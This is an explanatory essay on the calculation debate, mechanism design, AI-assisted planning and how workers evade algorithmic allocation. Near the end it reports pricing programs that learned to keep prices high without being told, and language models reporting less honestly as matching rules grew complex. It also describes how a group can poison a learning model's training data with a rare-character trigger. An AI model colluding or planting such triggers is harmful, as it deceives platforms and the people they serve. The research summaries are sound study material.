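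The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It would start with any set of prices, then raise the price of whatever was scarce and lower the price of whatever was left over until supply matched demand.

The same method could set wages. Ana prefers Moscow to Norilsk by 8 points and Boris by only 2. If a board keeps raising the pay in Norilsk, Boris will volunteer once the supplement passes 2, while Ana will stay in Moscow until it reaches 8, so the board can fill the job without asking about sick parents. Boris will not run away, because Norilsk is now worth more than 6 to him and escape is worth 5. A well-chosen wage deals with both problems in the example. It works less well if Ana is poor and Boris is rich, because she may then take the Norilsk job for the money even though she would suffer more there than he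 would.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from prices to knowledge. He wrote that nobody has all the information that would make planning the best use of resources a matter of logic. It is scattered in often contradictory pieces among many people, such as the manager who knows that a machine is idle or that somebody's skill "could be better utilized".

Hayek thought that much of this knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Soviet lists of graduate posts did this when they identified jobs only as "engineer". Hayek concluded that decisions had to be left to the "man on the spot", who would learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. For example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economize, although most of them don't know why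 it became scarce.

Hayek argues that planning fails even if everyone reports honestly, because the man on the spot cannot write down everything he knows in time for it to be useful. The argument also covers people's wishes, since society has to serve "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". The 10 and the 2 in Ana's row are knowledge of this kind.

Lange returned to the dispute in an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. He said that if he were rewriting his earlier essay, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the electronic age, and said it was slow and produced business cycles in the process.

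This answered an older objection, which Lange attributed to Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that nobody could solve so many equations. It did not answer Hayek's 1945 essay, which was about where the numbers in the equations would come from. Lange was also more cautious than his best-known lines suggest. He accepted that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he wanted the market to keep distributing consumer goods, partly to confirm or correct the computer's forecasts.

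### Hurwicz and honest reports

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist born in Moscow in 1917, added to the theory the possibility that people lie. According to the Nobel Prize's *Speed read* on his work, the exchanges between Lange and Hayek provided the background for it. He began by asking how a planner should decide when a good decision depends on information spread among many people (VoxEU, 2007). He treated a market, a plan or an auction as a set of rules that turns people's messages into an outcome, and asked what messages people would choose to send. The resulting field, mechanism design, has been in use since 1960.

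A rule is incentive-compatible if people do best by telling the truth. The strategy-proof rules for placing doctors and students meet a stricter standard, because under them telling the truth is best whatever other people do.

Under the following rule, neither Ana nor Boris can gain by lying about how much more Moscow is worth to them than Norilsk. Each states a figure, and whoever names the higher one gets Moscow and pays the other person's figure to the commission. If both are honest, Ana says 8, Boris says 2, and Ana gets Moscow for 2. Boris could win by saying 9, but he would then pay 8 for something worth 2 to him. If Ana said 1, she would lose a post she wants.

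The commission has to keep Ana's payment, though. If it passed the money on to Boris, he could collect 7 by claiming 7 instead of 2. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result of this kind for one buyer and one seller. As Ova summarizes it, no rule can at once make people honest, leave them free to refuse, pay for itself and always reach the best outcome.

Honest reports don't guarantee that people will stay, either. Under this rule Boris tells the truth, is assigned to Norilsk without extra pay, and leaves for the unregistered job worth 5. The commission therefore needs one incentive for telling the truth and another for staying in the assigned job. Soviet officials often offered neither and relied on documents and punishment instead.

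### Whether incentives were the deeper fault

Some economists think Hurwicz diagnosed central planning better than Hayek did. In their view, the planned economies failed mainly because people could get ahead by cheating or not working hard, and complexity was a lesser problem. The early job cuts at Shchekino support this view.

Incentives were part of the debate from the beginning. Mises wrote in 1920 that the loss of free initiative and individual responsibility was "the most serious menace to socialist economic organization". He complained that most socialists did not discuss the problem. Others replied that company directors run firms well without owning them, so the managers of state firms could do the same.

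A planner who wants to reward the right behaviour has to know what it is. If officials reward what they can measure, people will put their effort into that and neglect the rest. Soviet recruiters had quotas for how many people they signed up, and many of the recruits soon went home. Rewarding recruiters for recruits who stayed would have been better, but they would still have needed to know who was likely to stay and why.

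In the assignment of jobs and homes, incentives and shortage explain most of the visible failures, such as flight, bribery and overcrowding. Missing information probably explains more of the failures that were harder to see, in which people stayed where the state had put them but were less useful or less happy than they could have been.

The record also supports Mises less than his admirers suggest. The introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises says that the Eastern Bloc's disastrous experience had shown he was right all along. His thesis may well explain why Soviet planners found it so hard to tell which factories were worth building. But a government with perfect figures on costs could still have chosen to build tanks instead of dormitories, and its workers would still have run away.

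### What computers can now calculate

Ova argues that any full replacement for market prices must fail, either because the calculation is too hard or because the planner can't get truthful inputs. He concedes that the first objection is weaker than popularly claimed. The standard way to plan a whole economy is linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources when costs and outputs rise in proportion. On a machine that does a billion billion operations a second, solving a problem with ten billion variables would take about three billion years with an older method and about six days with the best method Ova cites.

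Ova's remaining argument about calculation concerns choices that come in whole units, such as whether to build a steelworks. For some of these problems, no fast general method is known, and none exists if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But proving the conjecture would rule out only a fast method that always finds the exact optimum. A planner could use a good approximation, and Ova accepts that markets do not find the optimum either.

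Some followers of Mises hope to prove that no algorithm could solve a planner's problem. In *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026) put Mises's basic ideas about human action into formal logic and checked their consistency by computer, but they leave that proof for future work.

Assigning people to posts is much easier than planning an economy. If the office knows how much each placement is worth, a standard method finds the assignment with the highest total value in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of people. For the 98,000 Belarusian graduates of 2024, that is about a million billion steps, which would take the machine in Ova's example about a thousandth of a second. Couples who need two posts together make the problem harder. Still, calculation is a minor obstacle compared with finding out the values and getting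 people to stay.

### Whether AI can collect what local people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and lets a central office process far more information.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. They first decide who owns the cafés. Each then chooses how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the possible partnerships among them.

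Suppose a café manager cannot pass on what she knows. If she owns the café, she benefits from learning about her customers even if she later falls out with headquarters, so she has a strong reason to learn. If headquarters owns it, she has less reason to learn, and headquarters' own incentives are no stronger, because the ovens are useless without her knowledge. Local ownership is therefore better, which is Hayek's conclusion reached through an argument about incentives.

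If AI can copy her knowledge, headquarters can own the café and the knowledge together. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's effort. When the cafés are run separately, her effort has a certain value with headquarters, and α is the share of that value she could realize alone. If α is 0.2, running the cafés together has to make her effort worth at least 60 percent more.

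The second version of the model allows for N cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle 50, central ownership is better if λ exceeds about 2.4. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better at lower values of λ.

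Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that firms began to centralize well before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. But the people in those shops had applied for their jobs and could quit. Even if AI can copy everything Boris knows about mining, that won't make him stay in Norilsk.

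The model also leaves out false reports. It assumes that once knowledge can move, it reaches headquarters intact, whereas a Soviet director could hide how many spare workers he had. Cameras and digital timesheets might have exposed him, but they would not have stopped the ministry from raising his targets afterwards, so he would still have had a reason to make idle workers look busy.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, and that predictions work less well for highly idiosyncratic ones. They expect these limits to matter less over time. That seems likely for choosing cookies, but it is less clear for choosing where to live, which people do only a few times and often because of one particular person.

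The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as easily decentralize power. A café chain's headquarters knows about marketing and supply from experience, for example, and AI could give a local owner the same skills. He also doubts that a model of the firm can support broad conclusions about command economies. His point about decentralization applies to placement too, since a program that predicts where a refugee will find work could advise the refugee as easily as it advises the official.

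### A planner that won every simulated contest

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares planning with markets in an invented economy of 150 industries and ten regions. The planner receives slightly inaccurate demand figures, calculates how much each industry must produce to supply the others, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, 140 firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A second market has steadier prices and larger reserves. A scoring program then adds up eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality and corruption.

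The planner's average score was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the improved one (lower is better). It also scored best in all 100 additional economies that Fernández Salguero generated as a check.

The simulation gave the planner large advantages, as Fernández Salguero shows. In a typical run, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and none could enter. The planner knew every industry's capacity and what it needed from the others, which is much of what Hayek said a planner could not know. The program also held the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. Despite the title, it did not include a polycentric system, meaning one with several partly independent centres of authority. The results show that the program runs as designed, and Fernández Salguero does not claim they show that planning is better.

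The test of lying is the part most relevant to assignment. The program assigned each of 1,500 participants a true level of need, had them exaggerate it by 15 to 140 percent, and penalized reports that differed from an independent audit. Lying made them worse off by 0.67 on average, and the audit caught 91 percent of the exaggerations.

That average could hardly have come out differently, because each person's share depends on their claim divided by the average claim. When everyone exaggerates, the average share stays at 1 and the only effect is the penalties. A single liar among honest people does better. Under the program's formula, someone with average needs who overstates them by 20 percent gets a share of 1.2 instead of 1. If the audit figure is accurate, the penalty is only about 0.02, because the heavier penalty starts at a discrepancy of 24 percent. Small lies would therefore benefit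 the liar, much as small exaggerations by Soviet managers usually went unpunished.

The test also assumes that an auditor can measure need independently. This is reasonable when the need appears in a medical record, but no audit could establish that Moscow is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Boris.

### Whether people must choose before anyone can know what they want

Ova thinks getting truthful inputs is the obstacle no computer can remove. If people can get more of something simply by saying they badly need it, everyone will say so and the statements will become worthless. If the planner charges for such statements, he has reinvented prices. People may also not know what they want until they have to give something up for it, so even an honest survey answer can be wrong.

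Ova extends this to AI. A planning model would learn people's preferences from records of what they chose when they had limited money. If the plan replaced the market, there would be no new records of this kind. Ova presents this as an argument, not a theorem. He says someone could refute it by demonstrating a way to learn people's preferences without making them give something up for what they choose.

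Part of this is too strong, because strategy-proof matching gets useful information from people without charging them. The choices do need to have consequences, since applicants have a reason to be honest only if they may have to live with what they list. Even then, some misstate their preferences, as the Israeli psychology applicants did.

Rankings, however, don't show how strongly people want a place. Ana and Boris would submit identical lists with Moscow first. A fair program would have to draw lots between them, which gives an average total of 11, the same as when both lied about a sick parent. To learn that Ana wants Moscow more, the commission would need evidence such as a medical record, or would have to let them give up something to get Moscow, such as money, a longer term of service or a later start.

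Ova's argument about AI applies most strongly to a system that assigns everyone. The Soviet Union never assigned everyone, so its planners could see which towns and factories people chose and which they left. Old records go out of date, as the Swiss refugee program's did when the pandemic changed the labour market, but planners keep getting new ones if they leave most people free to choose.

Evasion also produced such records. Workers who left tank factories chose to risk prison, and the tribunals reported to the government how many such cases they handled.

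## What the record predicts about allocation by AI

Soviet tribunals counted some of the people who refused an assignment, but ride-hailing and delivery companies can count almost every refusal, because their software offers each job to a particular driver or courier and records the answer. These workers commit no offence by refusing, and many have worked out how the software responds when they do.

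### Drivers who log off together

Uber and Lyft raise fares when an area has too few drivers for its passengers, a practice called surge pricing. Drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, created such shortages deliberately. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes one who said they knew when every plane landed and all switched off their apps five minutes before. They went back online once fares had risen. According to *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022), they did this several times a night, for a minute or two at a time.

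In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) use a game between two drivers to explain when drivers earn more by switching off the app. In this invented example based on their formula, the normal fare is $10, the surge fee is at most $12, and there are 1.5 passengers on average, who will pay any fare. A driver who has switched off can switch back on and take a passenger at the higher fare before it falls.

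| | First driver can expect | Second driver can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Only the first switches off | $7.00 | $14.00 |
| Both switch off | $16.50 | $16.50 |

A driver who switches off alone loses 50 cents, and the other driver gets most of the benefit. If both switch off, they more than double their earnings, so each needs to know that the other will do it. With 1.8 passengers instead of 1.5, a driver gains even by switching off alone, so the drivers don't have to coordinate.

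Schröder and colleagues also collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas in May and June 2019. In several cities, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, evening fares jumped repeatedly, much as they did at Reagan. The researchers thought drivers there were probably logging off, but they could not confirm this from prices alone.

Lyft threatened to remove drivers who manipulated fares. The airport reports also led to a cap on the surge fee, but Schröder and colleagues consider the cap ineffective. In the example, two drivers who switched off would still get $13.50 each under a cap of $8. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, describe other remedies from economists' models, including bonuses, a freeze period and a minimum price. In one model, the minimum price ends the price cycles.

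Drivers can also wait for better trips. If a surge doubles all fares, it adds $10 to a $10 trip and $40 to a $40 trip, so drivers have a reason to reject short trips. *Driver Surge Pricing* (2019) points out that drivers who do this earn more at the expense of the drivers who get the rejected trips. A company can remove the extra reward for long trips by adding a fixed sum to every fare instead of multiplying the fare.

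### Couriers who decline cheap orders

In 2019 two drivers for DoorDash, an American food delivery company, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver declined an order, the app offered it to someone else for about 25 cents more. They asked other drivers to decline orders that paid less than $7.

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner model the campaign in *Decline Now* (2024). The app offers a $4 order to a random idle driver and adds 25 cents after each refusal. Campaign members refuse until the pay reaches $7, and everyone else accepts at once. An order therefore reaches $7 only if the app picks campaign members 12 times in a row, and a member gets it only if the thirteenth driver picked is also a member. The table applies their formulas to three cases.

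| Campaign members among idle drivers | Orders that go to members at $7 | Average pay when a non-member takes the order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | $4.25 |
| 75% | 2.4% | $4.67 |
| 90% | 25% | $5.14 |

Even a large campaign mostly raises pay for non-members. But when there are too few drivers, the app has to keep raising its offer to the only one who is free, and members earn $6 an hour more than non-members in the model. In the simulations, larger campaigns could also do better by working in shifts, which leaves fewer drivers competing for orders at any time.

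Labour shortages put Soviet workers in a better position in this respect. A turner who left his assigned factory could count on other factories needing turners, whereas a courier who refuses an order usually has competitors waiting for it. A strike can make those competitors more tempted to take it. The organizer of a Deliveroo couriers' strike in Dublin told Dublin Inquirer that when strikers logged off, the app automatically offered more to anyone still working, up to €4.50 for a €3 delivery. A labour lawyer the newspaper consulted could not confirm that the app was designed to do so.

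Some workers deceive the software instead of refusing its offers. Sigg and colleagues list 30 cases of collective tactics. In one, Amazon delivery drivers hung phones in trees to get an advantage in offers that depended on location. *Algorithmic frictions*, by Rodrigues, Vale and Costa, describes couriers in Lisbon who faked their GPS positions and exploited weaknesses in the support chat, partly to cope with system failures. Criminals also fake their positions to steal freight, and Amazon Relay's *Geospoofing* presents the company's countermeasures as protection for honest hauliers.

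### What happens when drivers know the rules

An EU directive requires platforms to explain the main factors in their automated decisions, and member states must put it into national law by December 2026. Wang and Fielbaum simulated what drivers with AI assistants might do with this information. They built a model of Manhattan with 500 drivers, each played by a language model with the goal of maximizing that driver's income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to another zone. One version of the platform chose zones where it had just lost customers, and the other chose zones using a forecast of demand.

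The simulated drivers declined about 80 percent of these offers when they didn't have the rules and about 25 percent when they did. Explaining the rules cost the platform 3.7 percent of its profit when the platform reacted to lost customers, and nothing when it used forecasts.

With forecasts, simulated drivers who could refuse also did better than those who always obeyed. Their income, the platform's profit and the share of passengers served all rose by about 10 to 12 percent. Some refusals therefore corrected the platform's mistakes, much as the teacher in Novosibirsk improved on the official list of posts. But the simulated drivers remembered nothing from one decision to the next, so they had little chance to learn to log off together. Real drivers may also refuse for reasons unrelated to income.

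### How a small group can steer a program that learns

DoorDash's pay rule, as its drivers understood it, was fixed. Other platforms use programs that learn from their users' data, so users can also influence those programs by changing the data they provide. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) began the formal study of how groups can do this.

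Suppose a freelance platform trains a program to label résumés with skills. A group of freelancers adds the same rare character to their résumés and gets each one into the training data with the label "Python". Nobody outside the group uses the character, so the program learns to associate the character with that label. Later, the program gives the label to any résumé that contains the character.

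If the program fits its training data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least

1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

Here α is the group's share of all users and ξ is the share of unedited résumés that already contain the character. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those résumés point to a different label. If the group has 90 of 30,000 freelancers, α is 0.003. In the worst case, where Δ is 1, the group succeeds at least 97 percent of the time if one unedited résumé in 10,000 already has the character, and at least 67 percent of the time if one in 1,000 does.

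The result holds if the platform trains on the edited data without filtering it, members are typical of users as a whole, and they can change the labels as well as the résumés. In tests on almost 30,000 real résumés, Hardt and colleagues achieved near-perfect success by editing fewer than 100. When the group could not change the labels, it had to edit a few hundred.

A later paper, *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025), found that a common method of protecting privacy makes groups less effective. The method limits how much any one person's data can change the program and adds random noise, so it also weakens the pattern the group is trying to teach. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) found that when several groups act at once, those that attach different labels to the same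 signal weaken each other, while those with compatible goals can help each other.

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members of a collective can pool their data to estimate their chances before taking any risk. More members give better estimates, so the same percentage of users has more power on a large platform than on a small one. In all these experiments, the researchers had trained the models themselves. A company that noticed a strange character in 90 résumés could delete the character.

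Soviet factory directors who held back output also shaped the data that planners learned from, but each could do this alone for his own factory. Freelancers have to organize to have a similar effect, because one freelancer among 30,000 has almost no influence on a program trained on data from all of them.

### Systems that advise and systems that compel

A program's recommendation can be optional for the official who receives it but binding on the person assigned. In Switzerland, a placement officer can reject the canton that GeoMatch recommends for a refugee, but if the officer accepts it, the refugee cannot refuse. An Uber driver, by contrast, can ignore a suggestion to move to another zone.

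Advice can also become compulsory in practice. A platform that bars drivers for refusing too often leaves them a choice only if they can earn a living elsewhere. A system counts as compulsory here to the extent that people lose something they need by refusing.

Compulsion affects how people resist an assignment more than whether they resist. People who can refuse openly have little reason to forge a certificate, while those who would lose a home or a profession by refusing have a strong reason to look for an exemption or an official who will help. The predictions below mostly concern systems that compel people to accept assignments.

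### Six predictions

If a system exempts a category of people, the number who claim to belong to it will rise faster than the number who do. Soviet citizens married to get residence permits and divorced on paper to get a second flat. The office that places British doctors no longer accepts tenancy agreements as proof of address, presumably because of false claims. Rewards have the same effect as exemptions. Sigg and colleagues list couriers and restaurants that placed artificial orders so that the couriers would qualify for bonuses. A valuable new exemption with weak checks would be a good test of the prediction, which fails if claims stay in line with an independent count of those who qualify, such as one from hospital records.

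Local staff will bend the rules when they need to. Moscow managers hid runaway fitters because they had production targets to meet. Cini, who interviewed and observed food couriers in Ireland and Italy in 2022 and 2023, uses the term "compliant misbehaviour" for breaches of a platform's rules that benefit the platform. Swiss placement officers, by contrast, nearly always followed the computer's recommendation, which didn't threaten any target of their own. An agency could test the prediction by comparing how often its offices override the program. The prediction would be wrong if offices under pressure to fill posts overrode it no more often than the rest.

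Side markets should grow as the gap widens between what people are assigned and what they want, provided they can trade without the allocator's help. Soviet tenants could exchange flats and secretly pay the difference in value. Freelancers and clients who meet on the platform Upwork sometimes move their dealings off it, which shows that such markets exist today but not that they grow with the gap. A British doctor cannot quietly hand a hospital post to a friend, so the lack of a known black market in those posts doesn't count against the prediction. It would count against the prediction if tenants could trade easily but did not trade more after a new rule placed them much further from where they wanted to live.

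People will leave bad assignments when they can bear the consequences. This is the best supported of the six predictions, with evidence ranging from the builders who left Siberia to the British graduates who gave up medicine. If Switzerland let refugees move freely between cantons and the share who moved within three years stayed near 5 percent, that would count against it. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, though, most refusals disappeared once drivers had the rules. If real people behave the same way, some leave because they do not understand an assignment that would suit them.

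Secret evasion will hide the allocator's mistakes. A Soviet timesheet that listed an absent worker as present also hid whatever had made him stay away. A courier's fake GPS position is a similar false record, and planners who rely on it will misjudge where couriers are needed. Open refusal is more informative. A driver quoted by PBS said that Uber stopped sending him requests for shared rides after he had ignored them for two or three days. The company could tell that he did not want such rides, but not why. An allocator could test whether evasion hides its mistakes by surveying people anonymously and comparing their answers with its files. If the files were as accurate where evasion was common as where it was rare, the prediction would be wrong.

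Governments and companies will eventually legalize common breaches that are useful to someone with influence over the rules. Moscow's limit let factories lawfully hire the newcomers they wanted, and Belarus now lets employers request graduates by name. But the Soviet state responded to flight from the villages with passports in 1932 and exile in 1948, and Lyft responded to the airport log-offs with a threat. The prediction therefore has to be limited to breaches that help someone influential. That makes it the weakest of the six, because such a person is easy to find after a rule has changed. A fair test would list common breaches in advance and record who gains from each. The prediction would fail if, after ten years, the breaches that helped employers were no more likely to have been legalized than the others.

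### What AI gives each side

An allocator with AI could check claims that Soviet officials had to take on trust, by comparing an application with hospital, tax and population records in seconds. That would stop Boris from inventing a sick parent, but a sham marriage is harder to detect, because the register correctly shows that the couple are married. AI could also trace people through their phones and payments. Such tracing would have found many wartime runaways whom the police never reached.

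Computers could also take over the work of the illegal flat brokers. Everyone can list the home they most want, and a program can follow the chain from each person to the tenant of the home they chose. Eventually the chain returns to someone already in it, and everyone in that loop can move into the home they chose. The program then removes them and repeats this with everyone left. Sakharov spent a year arranging an exchange of five flats that a computer could have found almost at once. He would still have needed the district committee's approval, and families like the Orlovs would still have needed a lawful way to pay for extra space.

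The people being assigned have AI too. In Wang and Fielbaum's simulation, when the platform only reacted to lost customers, drivers with an AI assistant took fares from drivers who obeyed the platform. When the platform used forecasts, the assisted drivers mostly served passengers who would otherwise have gone without a ride. So whether one person's AI harms others can depend on the allocator's rule.

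AI assistants might also prevent some pointless mistakes, such as those of the Israeli applicants who asked for a place without funding. Wang and Fielbaum cite a 2026 study in which language models mostly reported honestly under matching rules that rewarded honesty, but less often as the rules became more complicated.

Coordination could become easier as well. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices high without being told to. Drivers' assistants might similarly learn to log off together, without a group chat that a company could infiltrate or a leader it could ban. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether AI agents that search on people's behalf will congest matching markets. When applying takes almost no effort, people can apply everywhere, and the allocator learns less from each application about what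 they want.

Appeals could have the same problem. A person who spends an evening writing to the housing office probably cares about the answer, but an AI can write an equally good letter for someone who hardly cares. Officials would then need better evidence of how much people care, or their own AI to read the extra letters.

A limit on letters per person would restrain the heaviest users, but it wouldn't hold down the total if AI led many more people to write. Suppose that each month 900 people write to a housing office once and ten people write ten times each, for a total of 1,000 letters. A limit of two letters per person would cut the total to 920, but if AI helped another 200 people to write one letter each, it would rise to 1,120.

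### Objections to the comparison

Poverty and Stalin's terror explain only part of the evasion in the Soviet record. Hunger and fear caused much of the wartime flight, and those reasons no longer apply. But most of the permit marriages, flat exchanges and northern resignations described here came after Stalin's death, when nobody went to prison for changing jobs. British doctors face neither hunger nor prison, and they still try to avoid regions they dislike.

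The objection is stronger about bargaining power. Soviet employers competed for workers. By contrast, Sigg and colleagues cite a study of a large Asian city where there were 200 to 650 ride-hailing drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. Workers who are that easy to replace may comply with an allocator that Soviet workers would have defied, so the Soviet record is a poor guide to how much today's platform workers can gain by refusing assignments.

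Another objection is that Soviet planners had only paper files and a few slow computers. Better computing would have prevented some failures, as the Swiss trial suggests. But Uber and Lyft had plenty of computing power in 2019, and drivers at Reagan Airport still raised their own fares. They could do so because the software responded to every shortage within minutes without checking the cause. A human dispatcher would have been slower but might have noticed that the cars were there.

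Surveillance could make hiding much harder, and a state willing to use it might keep more people in their assigned places than Stalin's police did. It would work less well where the people who see the data want the rule broken. Moscow's police, for example, gave in to managers who pleaded for limit workers. Keeping people in place also wouldn't improve their assignments, and planners might hear less about the bad ones.

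The hardest objection to answer is that AI may make so much so cheaply that rationing matters less. False claims and side markets should then shrink, because nobody bribes an official for something they can easily buy. The Soviet housing programme is a modest test of this. As the state built millions of flats, far fewer families had to share one, and a great deal of hardship ended. People then paid for better locations and buildings. More construction would have given the Orlovs the space they needed, but it might not have helped Lidia, who already had plenty of space and wanted to live near her daughter.

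Job assignment is harder to predict. If AI does most of the work, the state may have fewer posts to fill and less reason to compel anyone. But it may also have fewer good posts to offer, and people who cannot earn a wage may depend more on whoever allocates their income and housing. We can't tell from the Soviet record which is more likely, because Soviet planners were nearly always short of workers.
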